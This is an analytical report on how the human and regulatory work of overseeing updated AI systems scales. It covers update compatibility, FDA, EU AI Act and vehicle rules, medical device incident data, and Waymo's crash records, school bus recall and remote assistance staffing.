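Suppose an old version is right on 800 of 1,000 cases and a new one on 850. The new version gets 720 of the original 800 right, so its compatibility is 90%. It also corrects 130 of the old errors. The other 80 cases that the old version got right are now errors, which image recognition researchers later called *negative flips*. The negative flip rate is their share of all cases, here 8%.

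Before the update, a user who knew the system perfectly would check only the 200 cases out of 1,000 in which it failed, and every final answer would be right. If the user keeps checking the same 200 cases after the update, they will correct the 70 old errors that remain and miss all 80 new ones. The AI's accuracy has risen from 80% to 85%, but the accuracy of the AI and the user together has fallen from 100% to 92%. To catch the new errors, the user has to check all 1,000 cases until the new pattern is clear, which is five times as much work as before. Real users know a system less well, so both the loss and the extra work would usually be smaller.

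An update like this would pass a test that compares only the overall accuracy of the two versions. Measuring compatibility takes little extra work, because testers can run both versions on the same labelled cases and count the new errors. They need to count them separately for each patient group, since 80 new errors spread over the whole hospital are a different problem from 80 in the children's ward. The score also leaves out the 130 corrected errors, which users may keep checking for with no benefit.

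A developer can train the new version to avoid new errors by adding a penalty for each case that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. Bansal and colleagues tried this on data about reoffending, deaths in hospital and credit risk, and found that it could often make the new version considerably more compatible with the old one with only a small loss of accuracy. A drawback is that the penalty also discourages the new version from changing answers that the old version got right by luck or for reasons that no longer hold.

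The experiment used a simple task in which the errors followed a pattern workers could learn. Medical errors may depend on combinations of symptoms that no nurse would notice. If so, an update would destroy less knowledge, because the nurse would know little about the system's errors. The loss should be greatest for systems whose weaknesses are easy to learn. The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative recommends such systems because they are easier to oversee.

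### From the laboratory to the ward

These numbers are hard to apply to clinical work. Holstein and colleagues' participants worked for five minutes and earned pence per image. Nurses and doctors work long shifts for pay that seldom depends on individual decisions, and they may have seen the patient before the alert appeared. They also have professional duties, a reputation and the patient's welfare to consider. The economic models can include these motives in the reward for a correct decision, but none of these experiments measured how much they matter compared with a bonus. They could make clinicians much more attentive than the models predict. Mackworth's results suggest that clinicians will still miss some signals, since his participants did so with no obvious reason to miss them on purpose.

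Participants in laboratory studies also get faster feedback and see many more errors than people doing the real work. Mackworth's pointer made 12 double steps in each half hour, and the radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' study met 12 wrong suggestions. A reviewer of a good medical product might meet fewer in a year. Researchers make errors frequent because they would otherwise need thousands of cases per participant, so the conditions in which the theory predicts the worst attention are the hardest to study.

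Bansal and colleagues varied novelty directly, by changing the system while people were using it. None of these experiments varied the number of different groups or settings that one person had to oversee. A rough calculation suggests why variety matters. In the invented hospital, about 30 patients in the 2% group deteriorate every three months. If 60 nurses share their care equally, each nurse sees one such patient every six months. If the alert misses one in five, each nurse would see it miss a patient in this group about once every two and a half years, and in that time the maker would have replaced the alert ten times.

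## Legal documents: what testing and reporting regulators require

A nurse who sees the alert miss such a patient once in ten updates cannot tell whether any one update made the alert worse. Regulators give most of the work of checking for this to the maker, who has to test a product before releasing it and report on it afterwards. These rules show what regulators require, but not what companies and hospitals do or what makes anyone safer. They also show which duties grow with the number of changes, which with the number of patient groups, and which with the number of accidents.

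### When a changed medical device needs a new review

Most AI-enabled devices reach the US market through a 510(k) submission, in which the maker argues that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. After that, the maker decides whether each change requires a new submission. It must file one if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or alters the intended use in a major way. For other changes, the maker tests the new version and keeps its reasoning on file.

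The FDA aims to decide on a 510(k) within 90 days, not counting the time a maker takes to answer questions. If every quarterly update of the invented hospital's alert needed a submission, the next update would be due by the time the FDA cleared the previous one.

A predetermined change control plan replaces these repeated reviews with one review in advance. The FDA accepted the first plans in 2020, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), and Congress wrote them into law in December 2022. In its guidance of August 2025, the FDA divides a plan for an AI device into three parts:

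- The *description of modifications* lists the changes the maker expects to make. For the alert, an entry might be "retrain every three months on recent adult admissions, with the same inputs, to reduce false alarms".
- The *modification protocol* sets out how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release the update. It includes the pass marks that each new version must reach.
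- The *impact assessment* weighs the benefits and risks of each change, compares the changed device with the original and considers the combined effect of all the changes.

The third part is directly relevant to bio-creep because it compares each version with the original as well as with its predecessor. US law similarly requires a competitor that uses a device with a change plan as its point of comparison to compare its own product with the version the FDA reviewed, not a later one.

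The FDA's 2019 paper, which proposed an early form of these plans, gives an example of a change that a plan covers and one that it does not. In the example, a program warns intensive care staff when a patient becomes unstable, and its maker has planned to reduce false alarms without losing sensitivity. The plan covers a retrained version that does this and passes the agreed tests. The maker then finds that the program can also predict instability 15 minutes ahead and wants to add that claim to the labelling. The FDA has to review this change because the plan did not include the claim. In the invented hospital, a plan written for adults would also not cover extending the alert to children.

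A plan reduces the number of submissions, but the alert's maker would still have to test every new version. The law firm Hogan Lovells lists further duties that the FDA has stressed for adaptive products, such as defining how far a model's parameters may shift, notifying users and watching for drift across institutions and populations. Some of the work therefore moves from the regulator's reviewers to the maker's staff.

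The FDA published its broader guidance on the lifecycle of AI devices as a draft in January 2025. It recommends that makers report performance separately for groups defined by characteristics such as sex, age, race and ethnicity, with confidence intervals. The draft does not set a number of cases per group, so a maker could follow the recommendation and still publish a very uncertain figure for a small group. FDA guidance does not bind makers, even when final.

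### Incident reports and rates of error

Once a device is on sale, its maker has 30 days to report to the FDA any death or serious injury the device may have caused or contributed to, and any malfunction that could cause or contribute to one if it happened again. The maker has only five working days if it has to act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm. Hospitals have ten working days to report a death to the FDA and the maker, or a serious injury to the maker.

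These rules are better suited to a broken pump than to a statistical error. A malfunction is a failure to meet the device's specifications or to perform as intended. If the alert's specified sensitivity is 80%, it can miss 100 of the hospital's 500 deteriorating patients each month and still meet its specification. Suppose an update then lowers sensitivity in the 2% group from 80% to 60%. About ten patients in that group deteriorate each month, so the alert would miss about four of them instead of two. Staff who judge incidents one at a time would be unlikely to notice the change, so someone would have to compare rates.

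US law does not impose a general duty to supervise an AI device. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), whether software counts as a device under FDA guidance updated in January 2026 depends partly on whether a health professional can independently review the basis for its recommendation. A maker may therefore avoid some regulatory work by leaving more of the checking to clinicians.

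### The FDA's 2026 paper on generative AI

Generative AI produces text, images or other content, and a medical program that uses it may accept almost any question. On August 18, 2026, the FDA published a 30-page discussion paper on such products, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, with 26 questions for the public. The paper is not draft guidance and does not change policy. It also leaves open whether the FDA would need new legal powers to carry out the paper's ideas. Mondaq's *FDA's Generative AI Discussion Paper Signals A Break From The Past* argues that new legislation would almost certainly be necessary.

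The same article notes that in this paper the FDA no longer uses its old distinction between locked and adaptive algorithms. The distinction is harder to apply to generative products because, as Arnold & Porter note, a maker can change one without retraining the model, by editing its instructions, its safeguards or the way it looks up information. The company that supplies the underlying model may also update it on its own initiative.

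The FDA sketches a way to rate risk on two axes. The first is how independently the software acts, ranging from giving information to telling the user what to do, acting under supervision, and acting alone. The second is how much harm could result if someone relied on a wrong output. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes the FDA's examples, in which advice to use hydrocortisone for poison ivy ranks low and advice on whether chest pain needs emergency care ranks high, although the program takes no action itself. An output that tells the user what to do is no less directive if it adds "talk to your doctor."

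The FDA suggests that a product's position on the two axes could determine how much testing and monitoring it needs. Covington notes that the agency does not say how much evidence it would expect in each region of the grid, so regulators and developers cannot yet use the grid to calculate a number of cases or hours.

The FDA is considering testing the products with a competency assessment modelled on clinicians' training. The agency writes that it "may be unreasonable to evaluate every conceivable input" (quoted by DHInsights). Medical schools have the same problem, so they examine students on a selection of knowledge and skills. A maker would first run the finished product, not just the underlying model, through standard tests. Innolitics lists ten elements from which the maker would then choose, depending on the intended use. They include recognizing emergencies, staying within the product's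 purpose, calculating doses and giving consistent answers when a question is reworded. Another is performance by subgroup, which covers dialects, accents and literacy as well as demographic groups.

The second stage, which the FDA calls clinical confirmation, could take five forms:

1. The maker runs the product on records of real patients.
2. The product runs alongside normal care, but staff do not see its outputs.
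3. Trained actors play patients.
4. Clinicians judge the product's answers on real cases.
5. The maker conducts a prospective clinical study, which may be a randomized trial.

The ten elements keep the number of tests from growing with every combination of inputs, much as a covering array does. But the comparison with doctors is imperfect, because a model that answers the same exam questions may still fail on cases that any doctor would find easy. An examiner can infer something about how a doctor will handle untested cases because doctors share a long training and ordinary human abilities. A model can also change overnight, after which nobody knows how much of an earlier exam result still applies.

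### Less certainty before sale, more monitoring afterwards

The FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before sale if the maker does more monitoring afterwards. The law firm Wilson Sonsini describes three forms of monitoring in the paper. The maker could repeat the standard tests on a schedule and after events such as a change of the underlying model. Independent clinicians could review samples of real inputs and outputs. The maker could also run planned analyses to detect drift. The work of repeating tests grows with the number of changes, while the other two forms continue even if the product never changes. Arnold & Porter reports that the FDA is considering a range of controls on the changes themselves, from a record in the maker's files to FDA authorization before release.

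Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies obtain FDA clearance, strongly favours the trade. It argues that a study before sale covers one version and one test population, whereas monitoring can find failures that nobody predicted. It adds that companies would pay for more of the evidence after they start earning revenue. Its clients would benefit from this, but the FDA gives some support to its argument about evidence. According to Mondaq's *FDA Continues Focus on AI Fronts*, the agency noted in a 2025 request for comment that makers evaluate many AI devices mainly on past cases or fixed benchmarks, which are not designed to predict how the devices behave in use.

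Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, doubts that the FDA will let data gathered after sale fill gaps in the evidence on effectiveness. Earlier guidance already allowed this, but in her experience the agency has been reluctant to accept it. She also finds a gap in the quality rules, because they require new verification after a design change, but a product can drift without one. A more basic problem, in her view, is that the FDA does not discuss how makers should derive pass marks for a product whose outputs vary.

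The value of the trade depends on how quickly monitoring can find a failure. In the invented hospital, staff would need two weeks to measure the alert's overall sensitivity but 25 months to measure it for the 2% group, whose patients would bear the additional risk in the meantime. Monitoring can replace testing much more easily for common failures than for rare ones, unless many hospitals share their data.

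The FDA received more than 500 comments on the paper, with widely varying advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), filed on October 19, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the two axes but objects to several possible uses of them. The Chamber does not want a device's position on the grid to decide its legal class or its route to market. It also fears abrupt category lines, where a small difference in how a maker describes a product leads to a large difference in regulatory work. Companies might then design products to fit a category rather than to reduce risk.

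The Chamber also rejects broad claims of "competency" because they could imply that a system has general, human-like ability. It prefers tests of the specific tasks in the product's intended use. These would give clearer results for a narrow product, but a product with many tasks would need many tests, so the work would again grow with variety. The Chamber also opposes treating products for patients as riskier by default, which the FDA is considering because patients may be less able than professionals to recognize a wrong answer.

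Companies and clinicians had already disagreed in an earlier round of comments. *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reports that AdvaMed, which represents device makers, considered the FDA's existing powers sufficient, while the American College of Radiology wanted the agency to update its review pathways. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* reports that the head of the FDA's digital health centre has said the goal is formal guidance.

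### The European AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies its heaviest duties to "high-risk" systems. These include AI in products that already need an outside safety assessment, such as many medical devices, and AI for listed purposes such as hiring and credit scoring. Before sale, each system must pass a *conformity assessment*, a check that it meets the Act's requirements. An independent body does this for those medical devices, but for most listed purposes the maker assesses its own system.

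Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", meaning a change that the maker did not plan in the first assessment and that either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. For systems that keep learning after sale, the article exempts changes to the system and its performance that the maker set in advance and described in the technical documentation. This resembles the American change plan, although the Act does not prescribe the plan's three parts. A system could go through thousands of versions without a new assessment if all of them stayed within the documented limits, and the work of overseeing it would then depend on how the maker checks those limits.

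The Act requires the instructions for use to state the system's performance for specific groups only "when appropriate", and it sets no minimum number of cases.

Article 14, on human oversight, requires the maker to design the system so that its supervisors can understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse its decisions, stop it, and remain aware of automation bias. The oversight measures must match the system's risk, autonomy and context. Article 26 requires the organization using the system to choose supervisors with the necessary competence, training and authority.

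The Act sets no limit on how many cases one person may supervise. Article 14 specifies a number of people only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition, where two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. Awareness of automation bias may not be enough, since even experienced radiologists often followed wrong suggestions in the mammography experiment.

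Article 72 requires the maker to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, following a written plan. The effort must be proportionate to the system's risks. Article 73 requires the maker to report a serious incident within 15 days of learning about it. The limit is 10 days for a death, and 2 days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A maker may send an incomplete report first to meet the deadline.

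Article 73 also requires a maker investigating an incident to inform the authorities before changing the system in any way that could affect later analysis of the causes. A system that learns continuously keeps changing, so its maker would probably need to freeze it or save a copy of the version involved in the incident.

Medical devices also fall under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has its own monitoring duties and reporting deadlines of 15, 10 and 2 days. To reduce duplication, the AI Act allows a single independent body to assess a device under both laws and allows the maker to combine its monitoring plans. It also limits Article 73 reports for these devices to breaches of fundamental rights, since device law already covers injuries. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed leaving most AI requirements for medical devices to device law.

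The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect on July 27, 2026, postponed the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027 for AI used for the listed purposes, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems already on the market before the relevant date generally come under these duties only if their design changes significantly afterwards. This gives makers a reason to leave an old system unchanged, even when an update would help patients.

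### Cars and aircraft

Carmakers in Europe, Japan and many other countries need *type approval*, which is an authority's approval of a vehicle model before sale. UN Regulation No. 156 adds rules for software updates. An authority first checks the carmaker's process for managing updates and issues a certificate valid for up to three years. For each update, the carmaker must determine whether it affects an approved system, confirm that it suits the vehicles that will receive it and keep a record. If the update affects the approval, the carmaker must get the approval extended or obtain a new one before releasing the update. The authority's work therefore depends less on the total number of updates than on how many affect an approved system.

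UN Regulation No. 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane at up to 130 km/h without the driver watching the road. The driver must stay in the seat, belted and available to take over. If the driver does not respond to a request to take over, the car begins a manoeuvre to reduce the risk, normally no sooner than ten seconds after the request. The regulation defines human oversight much more precisely than the AI Act does, but it concerns one driver in one car and offers little guidance on remote supervisors responsible for a whole fleet.

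The UN forum scheduled a vote for June 2026 on a broader regulation for automated driving. The draft would require a *safety case* (a structured argument with supporting evidence), an audit of the maker's safety management, and reports on vehicles in service. These requirements can cover more varied driving conditions than a fixed list of track tests, but authorities would have to spend time judging the argument.

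In the United States, carmakers certify their own vehicles and generally do not need federal approval for a software update. The federal road safety agency relies on reports and recalls. Under the version of its crash reporting order that took effect in June 2025, companies have five days to report serious crashes involving automated driving or certain driver-assistance systems. These include any with a death, a person taken to hospital or an airbag deployment. For automated driving systems, companies must also report less serious crashes monthly if the property damage is likely to exceed $1,000. The number of reports rises with miles driven and crashes, not with the number of updates. The order does not require companies to report their total mileage, so the reports alone cannot show whether a new software version crashes more often per mile.

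The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) takes the most restrictive position on learning in service. Its 2024 guidance on machine learning covers models that makers train before approval and then keep fixed, and excludes learning during operation. A maker can retrain a model on the ground, but the new version is a change to an approved design, and a major change needs approval. Under the guidance, makers should also define the operating conditions and show that the training and test data cover them. In November 2025 the agency proposed its first detailed specifications for AI in aviation, again for models trained in advance.

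None of these rules sets the number of labelled cases per group, although this number largely determines the cost of testing for rare patients or conditions. The table compares what the rules do specify.

| Rules | Change that requires a new review | Evidence by group or condition | Time limit for reports | Role of the human supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US medical device rules | One that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, unless an approved plan covers it | Draft guidance recommends results by subgroup | Maker: 30 days, or 5 working days for urgent risks; hospital: 10 working days | No general duty |
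| EU AI Act | An unplanned change that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose | Results for specific groups "when appropriate" | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for widespread infringements or critical infrastructure | Understand, override and stop the system |
| EU Medical Device Regulation | A change to an approved device that could affect its safety or performance | Clinical evidence for the intended patients | 15 days; 10 for a death or unexpected serious decline in health; 2 for a serious public health threat | No general duty |
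| UN Regulations 156 and 157 | An update that affects an approved system | Tests under the stated driving conditions | Critical incidents, with no fixed number of days | Driver stays available to take over |
| US crash reporting order | None | None | 5 days for serious crashes; monthly for some others | None |
| EASA guidance and EU aviation rules | A major change to an approved design | Data must cover the operating conditions | 72 hours for reportable safety events | Depends on how independently the system acts |

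## Records from deployed medical devices and driverless cars

Companies have filed reports under these rules for years, and some also publish their own safety figures. These records cover real patients and real traffic, but companies compile them to meet a legal duty or to persuade the public, and seldom state how many hours people spent on oversight or which software version was running.

### What the FDA's database contains

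The FDA keeps reports of deaths, injuries and malfunctions in a public database called MAUDE. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) examines the database's reports on AI devices from 2010 to 2023. The study's dataset contains 823 devices and 943 reports, an average of 67 a year. The FDA had authorized about 950 such devices by August 2024.

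Two products account for 594 of the reports. One identifies microbes in laboratory samples, and the other measures blood glucose with a phone app. The other 820 or so devices have 349 reports between them, so more than half of those devices have none. The paper states that fewer than five devices account for more than 98% of the reports, compared with about 85% for devices without AI. Its table doesn't support the 98% figure, since the four product categories with the most reports add up to 776, or 82%.

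A device with few or no reports isn't necessarily safe. One platform for monitoring patients remotely had only two reports, both about its failure to send emergency alerts to the right people. A long list of reports may come from a diligent maker or a widely used product. MAUDE doesn't record how often people use each device, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from the reports.

All 943 reports omit where the event happened. The date is missing from 32%, compared with 22% for medical devices in general, and the reporter's occupation is missing from 30%, compared with 13%. The paper also reports that 73% don't state whether the reporter was a health professional, though the counts it lists come to 65%. The missing locations matter most for AI devices, because their performance can vary between hospitals.

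The report categories can also mislead. Makers filed 91% of the reports as malfunctions and two as deaths, but both death reports indicate that the device was unrelated to the death. In another case, a maker reported an injury because a heart scan analysis had missed a patient's disease. The maker later investigated and found that a human analyst had made the mistake.

Drift and subgroup failure hardly appear in the records, because they show up only in rates across many cases and the system takes reports one event at a time. In an example from Babic and colleagues, a device gives each of 100 patients an 80% chance of disease, but only 30 are ill. No single patient's case would prompt a report. Doctors who find a program useless may also ignore it without reporting it.

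Babic and colleagues suggest that device makers check for unstable results and tell the FDA every three months about significant changes in training data or conditions of use. If all 823 devices had something to report every quarter, makers would file about 3,300 reports a year, 50 times the present number. The real figure would be lower because many devices would change less often. But each report could take far longer to prepare than one about a broken part, because staff would first need labelled cases from the places where the device is used.

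Such reports would also show how often makers update their devices, which the incident reports do not. The 43 change control plans among devices authorized from 2023 to 2025 are a poor measure of how often updates happen, because a maker may have a plan and never use it.

### The decline at Penn Medicine

At the University of Pennsylvania Health System, an algorithm predicts which cancer patients are likely to die and prompts their doctors to talk with them about treatment and end-of-life wishes. During the COVID-19 pandemic it became 7 percentage points worse at predicting who would die, according to a 2022 study led by the oncologist Ravi Parikh. KFF Health News' *Health Care AI, Intended To Save Money* reports that a routine technical check revealed the decline. Parikh told the outlet that the tool had failed hundreds of times to prompt a conversation with a patient who needed one. Some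 of those patients may have had chemotherapy they would otherwise have declined.

A doctor who gets no prompt sees the same screen as for any low-risk patient, so none of these failures would have looked like a malfunction. But a fall of this size across all patients is not hard to measure. If the hypothetical hospital's alert lost 7 points of sensitivity, it would miss 35 more patients a month, and two weeks of labelled cases would probably raise suspicion. Deaths are also easy to label. The harm therefore depended less on how much work the test took than on how soon somebody ran it and how long staff had to wait to learn which patients died.

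A fixed schedule of checks works better for slow changes than for a sudden one. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* measures both kinds of change in a model used throughout the US veterans' health service. It compares risk scores from 2016 and 2018 to measure gradual change before the pandemic, and scores from 2019 and 2020 to measure the shock. Outcomes come from the year after each score, so even a prompt analysis would have found the effects of the shock late. After an event like a pandemic, a hospital could check the model's inputs first, for example by looking for a fall in the number of blood tests.

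Parikh believes that several other medical algorithms got worse during the pandemic, and he told KFF Health News that many institutions don't routinely monitor theirs. If he is right, the known declines come mostly from hospitals that check for them, and a count of published cases would make those hospitals appear to have the worst algorithms.

### Driverless miles and crashes

Driving records have an advantage over MAUDE because one large company, Waymo, publishes its mileage. Its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Waymo estimates that they had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 82%, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries. The first estimate implies about 185 injury crashes instead of 1,026. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (2026)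 gives a difference of 55 for serious-injury crashes, which implies about three instead of 58. Even allowing for the role of luck in such a small number, the rate would be at least 85% below the human one.

The figures for human drivers are partly estimates. According to Clubic, Waymo makes a 32% correction for injury crashes that human drivers don't report. Without the correction, its cars would still have about three quarters fewer injury crashes than human drivers. The comparison covers only city streets, not freeways. Clubic adds that Waymo doesn't yet have enough miles to report on fatal crashes alone.

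In July 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, published an independent analysis of about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. Injury crashes were 81% less frequent, close to Waymo's own figure. In Austin, Waymo's crash rate was 4% higher than the human rate, but a difference that small could easily be chance. Even the 15.8 million miles Waymo had driven in Austin by March 2026 would produce only about 64 crashes at the average human rate, and a count that size commonly varies by 12% through chance alone.

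The independent study still depended on Waymo for the mileage. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* notes that no other company volunteers its driverless mileage. A company with a worse record has less reason to do so, so Waymo's record is a poor guide to the industry's. The institute's president, David Harkey, warned that the current data collection system isn't good enough to keep monitoring a large expansion, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026).

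Infobae also reports two objections to the comparison. Some critics argue that human drivers' figures include old cars, so part of the difference may come from automatic emergency braking rather than better driving software. Phil Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, thinks overall totals can serve as public relations and play down unusual failures. Neither objection gives much reason to doubt that Waymo's cars have injured fewer people per mile. Koopman's objection matters more for oversight, because a new software release can introduce an unusual failure that hardly changes the total.

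### How many miles belong to one version

Waymo's total of 271.3 million miles is close to the 275 million that the RAND formula required without a death, but the formula assumed a system that stays the same, and Waymo's miles come from many software releases. The downloadable files in *Waymo Safety Impact Data Hub Release Notes* (Waymo, 2025) break down mileage by location and not by version, so outsiders have to estimate how far each version has driven.

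According to a recall, the software release that Waymo dated August 20, 2025 reached most of its cars in mid-September, and the company replaced it about eight weeks later, between November 5 and 17. NHTSA, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, put Waymo's driving at about two million miles a week that October, so this release drove about 16 million miles, or 6% of the total to June 2026. The table divides these miles among the cities in proportion to the mileage that Waymo reported through March 2026, then applies the crash rate from the IIHS study.

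| City | All driverless miles through March 2026 | Estimated miles on the recalled software | Crashes to expect at 1.28 per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 80.6 million | 5.8 million | 7.5 |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 67.1 million | 4.9 million | 6.2 |
| Los Angeles | 51.8 million | 3.8 million | 4.8 |
| Austin | 15.8 million | 1.1 million | 1.5 |
| Atlanta | 5.4 million | 0.4 million | 0.5 |

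The shares in autumn 2025 were probably somewhat different, but the estimate still shows the problem. If the new software had doubled the crash rate in Austin, Waymo would have expected three crashes there instead of 1.5. With unchanged software, three or more would happen by chance about 19% of the time. Crash counts therefore can't show that the latest release is as safe in Austin as the one before it, although they can show that the whole series of releases has been safer than human drivers.

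Results become more certain as the fleet drives more. By spring 2026 the fleet was covering about four million miles a week, so it would drive about 32 million miles on a release that lasted eight weeks. But it has driven almost no miles in a city it has just entered, so the results there will be the least certain for some time.

### A fault that came with an update

Because of a fault in the recalled software, Waymo's cars stopped or slowed down for school buses with flashing red lights and extended stop arms, then drove on while the signals were still active. American drivers must stop for these signals because children may be crossing.

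Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software already had a feature to keep cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The August release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. With the new predictions, the software could determine that a car waiting behind or opposite a school bus was in the way and should move. The older feature had not caused this problem before. An engineer who reviewed only the changed part of the software might therefore have missed the fault, which supports the doubts of Bloomfield and colleagues about reusing evidence from earlier versions.

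Monitoring did catch this decline before anyone was hurt, and the fault caused no collisions. On September 22, Waymo's field monitoring detected a car that slowed to 5 mph and then passed a bus. In October, engineers investigated a rising rate of such events and found the cause. A safety committee decided on October 30 to release a fix ahead of the normal schedule, and all the affected cars had it by November 17.

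This success needs some qualification. Waymo finished the repair eight weeks after the first known event, and police or local authorities issued 12 citations in that time. NHTSA had opened an investigation on October 17, after a Waymo car passed a school bus in Georgia, so the company was under outside pressure while it looked for the cause. The account of the monitoring comes from Waymo itself.

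The fault was also easier to detect than most. The Austin school district reported 19 violations since the start of the school year, about 1.5 a week, in a letter in NHTSA's file. By the estimates above, Waymo's cars in Austin would have had a crash only about once every five or six weeks. Passing a stopped bus is also easy to define and to see on video. A slight loss of skill at judging the speed of cyclists would show up less often and be harder to define and to see.

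### Why the fix did not end the problem

Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo believed the November update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses. The Austin school district disagreed. Five of the 19 violations it had counted came after Waymo's November 5 letter about the software updates. Some of these may have involved cars that didn't yet have the fix, since the rollout took until November 17. But School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that the district's count had reached 24 by mid-January. Violations had become less frequent, though the winter holidays probably explain part of that.

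One of the later incidents had a different cause. On January 12, 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a bus and sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. These details come from the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), which also records that five other vehicles, all ordinary passenger cars, passed the same bus. Waymo's claim to be better than human drivers may well be true, but human drivers are a low standard for comparison in this case.

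The car correctly stopped on its own, but the human assistant who was supposed to make up for the software's uncertainty gave a wrong answer. To prevent a repeat, Waymo would have to change the assistants' training, the pictures they see or the weight the software gives their answers. Another correction to the car's predictions would not be enough.

The record is less clear about how much the problem depended on local conditions. Waymo told The Independent that it had worked with the Austin district to collect data on different light patterns and conditions, which suggests that the local buses posed a particular difficulty. But the recall report describes a fault in software that ran in every city. Austin's buses also carry cameras that film vehicles passing the stop arm, so the district could count violations that would go unnoticed elsewhere. We can therefore infer little from the recorded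 violations, 19 in Austin and six in Atlanta, about which city had the worse problem.

NHTSA reopened the matter in November 2026 with an inquiry into 2,895 vehicles. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the incidents known to the agency happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March. Any lasting improvement came at least three months after the update that Waymo first expected to solve the problem.

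### From city streets to freeways

Freeways caused a similar problem. Waymo began running driverless taxis on California freeways in November 2025. In April and May 2026, some of its cars failed to recognize closed ramps and construction zones in California and Arizona. The company paused freeway rides in May and recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles in June, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. It resumed the rides in July, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*, and extended its service area in California in August.

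On November 5, three Waymo cars drove into a construction zone on a California freeway. The next day, another tried to get past Highway Patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic. The state banned the company's driverless cars from its freeways on November 11. Waymo then stopped commercial freeway rides in every market but kept testing with trained specialists behind the wheel, according to Kelety (2026), in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*.

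Waymo had driven more than 200 million miles on city streets by then, but its cars still had a weakness on freeways. This episode is also the clearest evidence that a new setting increases human work. For freeway testing, Waymo went back to the most labour-intensive kind of supervision, with a specialist behind the wheel of each car, whereas a remote assistant can serve dozens of cars.

### Remote assistants per car

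In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey asked seven American companies how often their driverless cars get help from remote assistants. All seven refused to say, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. The truck company Aurora wrote only that the frequency "varies" (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*). May Mobility, another of the seven, replied that companies don't measure these sessions in a standard way, so comparing them could mislead. This is a fair objection to ranking companies, but it doesn't explain why a company can't publish how its own frequency changes over time.

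Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) discloses that about 70 assistants are on duty at any time for 3,000 vehicles, which each week drive over four million miles and provide over 400,000 rides. That is one assistant for about every 43 vehicles. But many of the vehicles are parked or charging at any moment. If moving cars average 25 miles an hour, only about 950 are on the road at once, or about 14 per assistant.

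Seventy people on duty around the clock make 11,760 hours a week. Per unit of use, this comes to:

- about 1.8 minutes of an assistant's time per ride
- about 2.9 hours per 1,000 miles

A taxi driver averaging 25 miles an hour would need 40 hours to cover the same 1,000 miles. The comparison changes if only miles with a passenger count, because Waymo drives nearly half of its California miles without one (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). If that share held everywhere, Waymo's figure would be nearly 6 hours per 1,000 miles with a passenger on board.

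These hours leave out much of the human work. Waymo's reply to Markey describes the assistants as a small part of the staff who support the fleet, and it mentions professional drivers who validate the technology. The ratio also leaves out engineers who investigate faults and test releases. Companies give assistants different powers. Tesla's can drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles an hour, while Waymo's only advise, except that they have a tool for moving a stopped car out of a traffic lane. Waymo had never used that tool outside training.

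Waymo told Markey that requests for help have not grown in proportion to mileage, because software improvements have "materially reduced" the number per mile, but it gave no figures. It also wrote that the car resolves the vast majority of requests itself before an assistant answers. A drop in requests therefore need not reduce human work by the same proportion, since the requests that disappear may be the ones that took no human time.

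The count of 70 assistants is for a single date, so nobody outside Waymo can tell whether the number of vehicles per assistant changed as the fleet entered new cities. Infobae put the fleet at about 4,000 vehicles by September 2026. At that size, 70 assistants would each have served about 57 vehicles, and Waymo would have needed about 93 assistants to keep the ratio at 43.

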